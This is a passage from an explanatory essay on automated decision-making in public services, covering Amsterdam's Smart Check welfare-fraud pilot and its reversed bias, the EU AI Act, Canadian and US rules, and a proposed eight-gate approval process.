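The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the developers removed variables that might lead to discrimination, and the project went ahead.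 Members of the elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, when the city planned to start its pilot.

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications over several months in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

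In the city's more favourable account, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center's text, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications.

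Small numbers could explain why the city called its bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 40 of the men and 49 of the women. The rate for women would be about 22 per cent higher, a difference of nine people. A gap at least that large would appear in about a third of such pilots even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

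In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. It returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own tests had found to be biased.

### Did the safeguards work?

The safeguards worked in that the city stopped Smart Check after 1,600 applications, whereas Robodebt had reached more than 400,000 people before Australia ended it. But the live pilot and the politicians' fear of another scandal ended Smart Check, not the safeguards on paper. The model had already passed an impact assessment, a bias test and an outside review, and the city had announced in the register that it was fairer and more effective than its staff.

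Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and some of its faults looked fixable. More than half of its training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have prevented the excess investigations, but it has no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

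Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that no technical change could save the project. He argued that equal results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would not prevent unfair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes, and that the city could never test every combination. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the same objection applies to caseworkers. De Zwart also questioned whether a government should judge people's future conduct by data about the past.

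Smart Check's failure suggests that screening welfare applications was a poor task to automate, though it does not show that software can never do it. Few applications were fraudulent, a wrongful investigation could do real harm, and the model learned from staff judgements that the city considered subjective. Investigating a random sample of applications would have measured errors better, but it would have burdened people whom nobody suspected. A system that kept learning would have been even harder to judge, whereas Smart Check stayed the same long enough for people to test it.

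### What EU law requires in advance

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

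A city that used AI to rank families by their shopping habits, and refused school places to those at the bottom, would break this rule. The rule would generally allow a benefits office to use benefit records to select claims for checking, so long as the consequences were proportionate. It would also allow the hypothetical reward for drivers, because that does not score anyone. Suining's points scheme might have fallen outside the ban because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote, and Suining's officials fixed every deduction in advance.

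Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. National regulators did not gain their enforcement powers until August 2026, 18 months after the ban took effect (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

The Act permits the use of systems it calls high-risk but imposes duties. These include software that decides who gets public benefits and educational software that evaluates learning, even if a school uses the results only to choose the next exercise. A European version of the Taipei programming platform would probably count as high-risk, but a European version of Freadom might not, because it predicts which stories a child will finish rather than what the child has learned.

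Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. If a system continues to learn in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs, a loop that can form in police records. But changes that the supplier described in advance do not require a new assessment, so a learning platform could end up behaving quite differently from the version its supplier assessed.

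None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education, employment, public benefits and similar uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date does not depend on when technical standards are published. Systems already in use by then generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though the original Act required those made for public authorities to comply by August 2030 regardless.

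Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU has gained time without fixing them. One change would have been useful in Amsterdam. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations that use any AI system, not just suppliers of high-risk ones, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

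Public bodies will have a further duty of their own, the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before first using most high-risk systems, they must describe:

- how, how long and how often they will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it might do them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

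They must send the results to the national regulator and update the assessment when the facts change. The duty does not require them to show they need the system, consult the people affected or get the regulator's permission. Amsterdam did more for Smart Check, including a human-rights assessment and several meetings with the Participation Council, but still could not defend the resulting model.

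### Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it in 2025. Before a system goes into use, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire, and publishes the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, with cut-offs at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the maximum. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for expert review and explanation, and at the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

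A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards can reduce its risk score by 15 per cent. A system that scored 56 per cent would then drop from the third level to the second, where software may decide alone. The reduction makes sense if the safeguards work, but a department could also earn it with safeguards that are documented but mostly not put into practice. The directive also does not cover schools, which the provinces run.

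The White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer affected people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must cover expected benefits and costs and include an independent review, which others in the same agency can do. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

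The American rules come closest to requiring agencies to show that they need a system, because agencies must state its expected benefit and cost. But the exceptions weaken these rules. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, small and short pilots can be exempt, and an agency might argue that the rules do not apply because software was only one of many influences on a decision. The memorandum replaced one that the previous administration issued in March 2024, and a later administration could replace it just as easily. Neither the Canadian nor the American rules bind local governments, which run many schools, police forces and welfare offices.

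### What the rules leave out

All three sets of rules require some monitoring, which can reveal that a system has become less accurate or more biased. The rules largely take the system's goal as given, but that goal can shift without anyone changing the software. Cristianini and Scantamburlo warn that this can happen when a system rewards people for how they compare with others.

Suppose an employment office gives a bonus to jobseekers who send at least 10 per cent more applications than last month's average. The average starts at 10 a month. If everyone does just enough to earn the bonus, it rises to 11, then 12.1, and after eight months it is above 21. The software counts applications correctly and applies the same rule to everyone, so it would pass both an accuracy test and a bias test. But the system was meant to encourage a reasonable search for work, and jobseekers must now send more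 than twice as many applications as at the start to earn the bonus, while employers receive many careless ones.

The rules also require each system to be assessed only on its own. A school platform, a benefits score and a police model could each pass, yet a family that did badly in all three would have nowhere to report the combined effect. Nor do the assessments measure how the pressure to join a scheme can increase as it grows. A voluntary scheme with a few hundred members may pose little risk when a public body assesses it, but become unavoidable once a million people have joined.

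### A sequence of gates

A public body could fill many of these gaps by requiring each proposal to pass a series of gates, with the cheaper ones first so that a weak proposal fails before much money is spent on it. Amsterdam held its council vote last, after more than four years of work. The full sequence is untested, although there is some evidence for most of its parts.

| Gate | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
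|---|---|---|
| 1. A case for need | Complex software where something simpler would do | Staff time to measure current practice |
| 2. A public decision on the goal | Disputed choices hidden in settings | Months of debate, possibly without agreement |
| 3. Separate data and scores | One bad score harming a person everywhere | Repeated paperwork and some missed errors |
| 4. A simulation of feedback | Swings and runaway loops | Slower adjustment once in use |
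| 5. A controlled trial with stopping rules | Software that works only on old data | Often a year or more of delay |
| 6. An independent audit | Mistakes and untested claims by the operator | Months of expert work |
| 7. An appeal and an offline route | Uncorrected errors and forced participation | Caseworkers, counters and paper forms |
| 8. An expiry date | Drifting goals and systems nobody reviews | Repeated reviews and less certainty for suppliers |

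An argument that the software is needed should compare it with cheaper changes. Wisconsin scored individual students' risk of dropping out for about a decade before researchers calculated that directing help to high-risk schools and districts would probably have worked as well. In Amsterdam, council member Elisabeth IJmker asked whether the money for Smart Check could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

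At the second gate, an elected body would vote on the target, the measure of fairness and who may change either. Amsterdam's data team and officials made a political decision of this kind when they chose between the rows of the city's fairness table, before the council had heard of the project. There is little evidence that a vote produces better systems, but the Participation Council's objections did change the design, and Boston's school committee chose a fairer assignment procedure after a public argument.

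Estonia's separate databases show that a state can provide convenient services without merging its records. The case for separating scores is mainly theoretical, such as the earlier calculation of how linked scores can magnify a loss. Separation can hinder bias tests, which may need data on nationality or ethnicity that the system should not use. A separate team could hold that data and run the tests.

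A simulation can test whether a control loop settles when people respond more or less strongly than expected. In the traffic scheme, suppose each extra euro removes *r* thousand trips, so that

new error = (1 − *rk*) × old error.

The error shrinks only if *rk* is between 0 and 2. If the city knows only that *r* lies between 1 and 4, it has to keep *k* below 0.5. With *k* = 0.4, the multiplier lies between 0.6 and −0.6 for every *r* in that range, so the scheme settles, though it may take several rounds where a larger *k* would have taken one or two. A simulation cannot reveal a response that nobody thought to include. Smart Check's tests on past applications had a similar limit, because those applicants could not react to the model.

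A controlled trial should keep the old process running for a randomly chosen comparison group. Such a group would have settled much of the dispute over Smart Check's performance. If participants influence one another, people in the comparison group may also change their behaviour, so the trial should assign whole schools or districts to the new system, as the trial in Sierra Leone did with classes. The stopping rules should be in writing before the trial begins. For instance, the trial could end if investigations rise by a tenth. The city would also need about 13,000 applications, eight times as many as in Smart Check's pilot, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the invented gap of 40 men to 49 women.

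Outsiders can audit a system without seeing confidential records, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* shows. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' data, so the reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned only totals. This is how the reporters found the bias against parents. The method still relies on the operator's honesty, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor needs the training data, the model and the code, which Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* calls the "holy trinity" of algorithmic accountability. For a system that keeps learning, the auditor also needs dated copies of the model and a record of how participants behaved, because the same code can produce different rules in different places.

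Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. Audits before deployment therefore need to continue after it, and the body needs a working appeals process from the first day. As Robodebt showed, someone also has to look for patterns in the rulings. The offline route should be in place before the system starts, while the old counters are still open.

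An expiry date ends the system's authority to operate unless the elected body renews it. The body must therefore decide whether to continue the system, which gives it a regular occasion to compare the original goal with what the system now rewards. Expiry dates in other laws have had mixed results. The US Congress attached them to several surveillance powers in 2001 and renewed some for years, but let two lapse in 2020. An elected body could not realistically let a public system expire if the staff who used to do the work had gone.

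Not every system needs to pass all eight gates. An agent that only learns when to send licence reminders could reasonably go to a small trial after a brief check that it is needed, but a system that learns whom to investigate or whose payments to reduce should have to pass all eight.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people when the existing service is slow, unfair or hard to reach. Amsterdam's decision left applicants with caseworkers whose mistakes fell unevenly on women and Dutch citizens. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city's executive argued in a letter that giving up algorithms entirely would also end benefits such as early help for people with growing debts (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

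Whether to wait depends on how likely the system is to fail and how much damage it would do. Suppose a city's new system would spare 1,000 people a year from wrongful investigation if it works, but would wrongly penalise 5,000 a year if it fails, and nobody would notice the failure for two years. The city could instead try the system on a tenth of the population for a year, then extend it to everyone if it works or stop it if it fails. If the trial reliably reveals a failure, this approach does more good over the two years whenever the chance of failure is above about 9 per cent. Below that, the city should deploy the system to everyone at once. After Robodebt, the childcare benefits affair and Smart Check, few public bodies could credibly claim such a low risk for fraud-detection software.

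They could claim it more easily for software that offers help. Amsterdam has used a system called DIAfragma since 2022 to try to get everyone who qualifies for low-income support to use it, according to Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma*. A household that such a system selects by mistake may get an offer it cannot use, which is far less serious than an investigation. De Zwart suggested that the city build software to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied for it.

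A staged introduction can also reduce the harm of delay. If a city can extend a promising service to only a few districts at a time, it can choose the order by lottery and use the later districts as a comparison group until they receive it. Meanwhile, it can start repairing the old process without waiting for any software. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.
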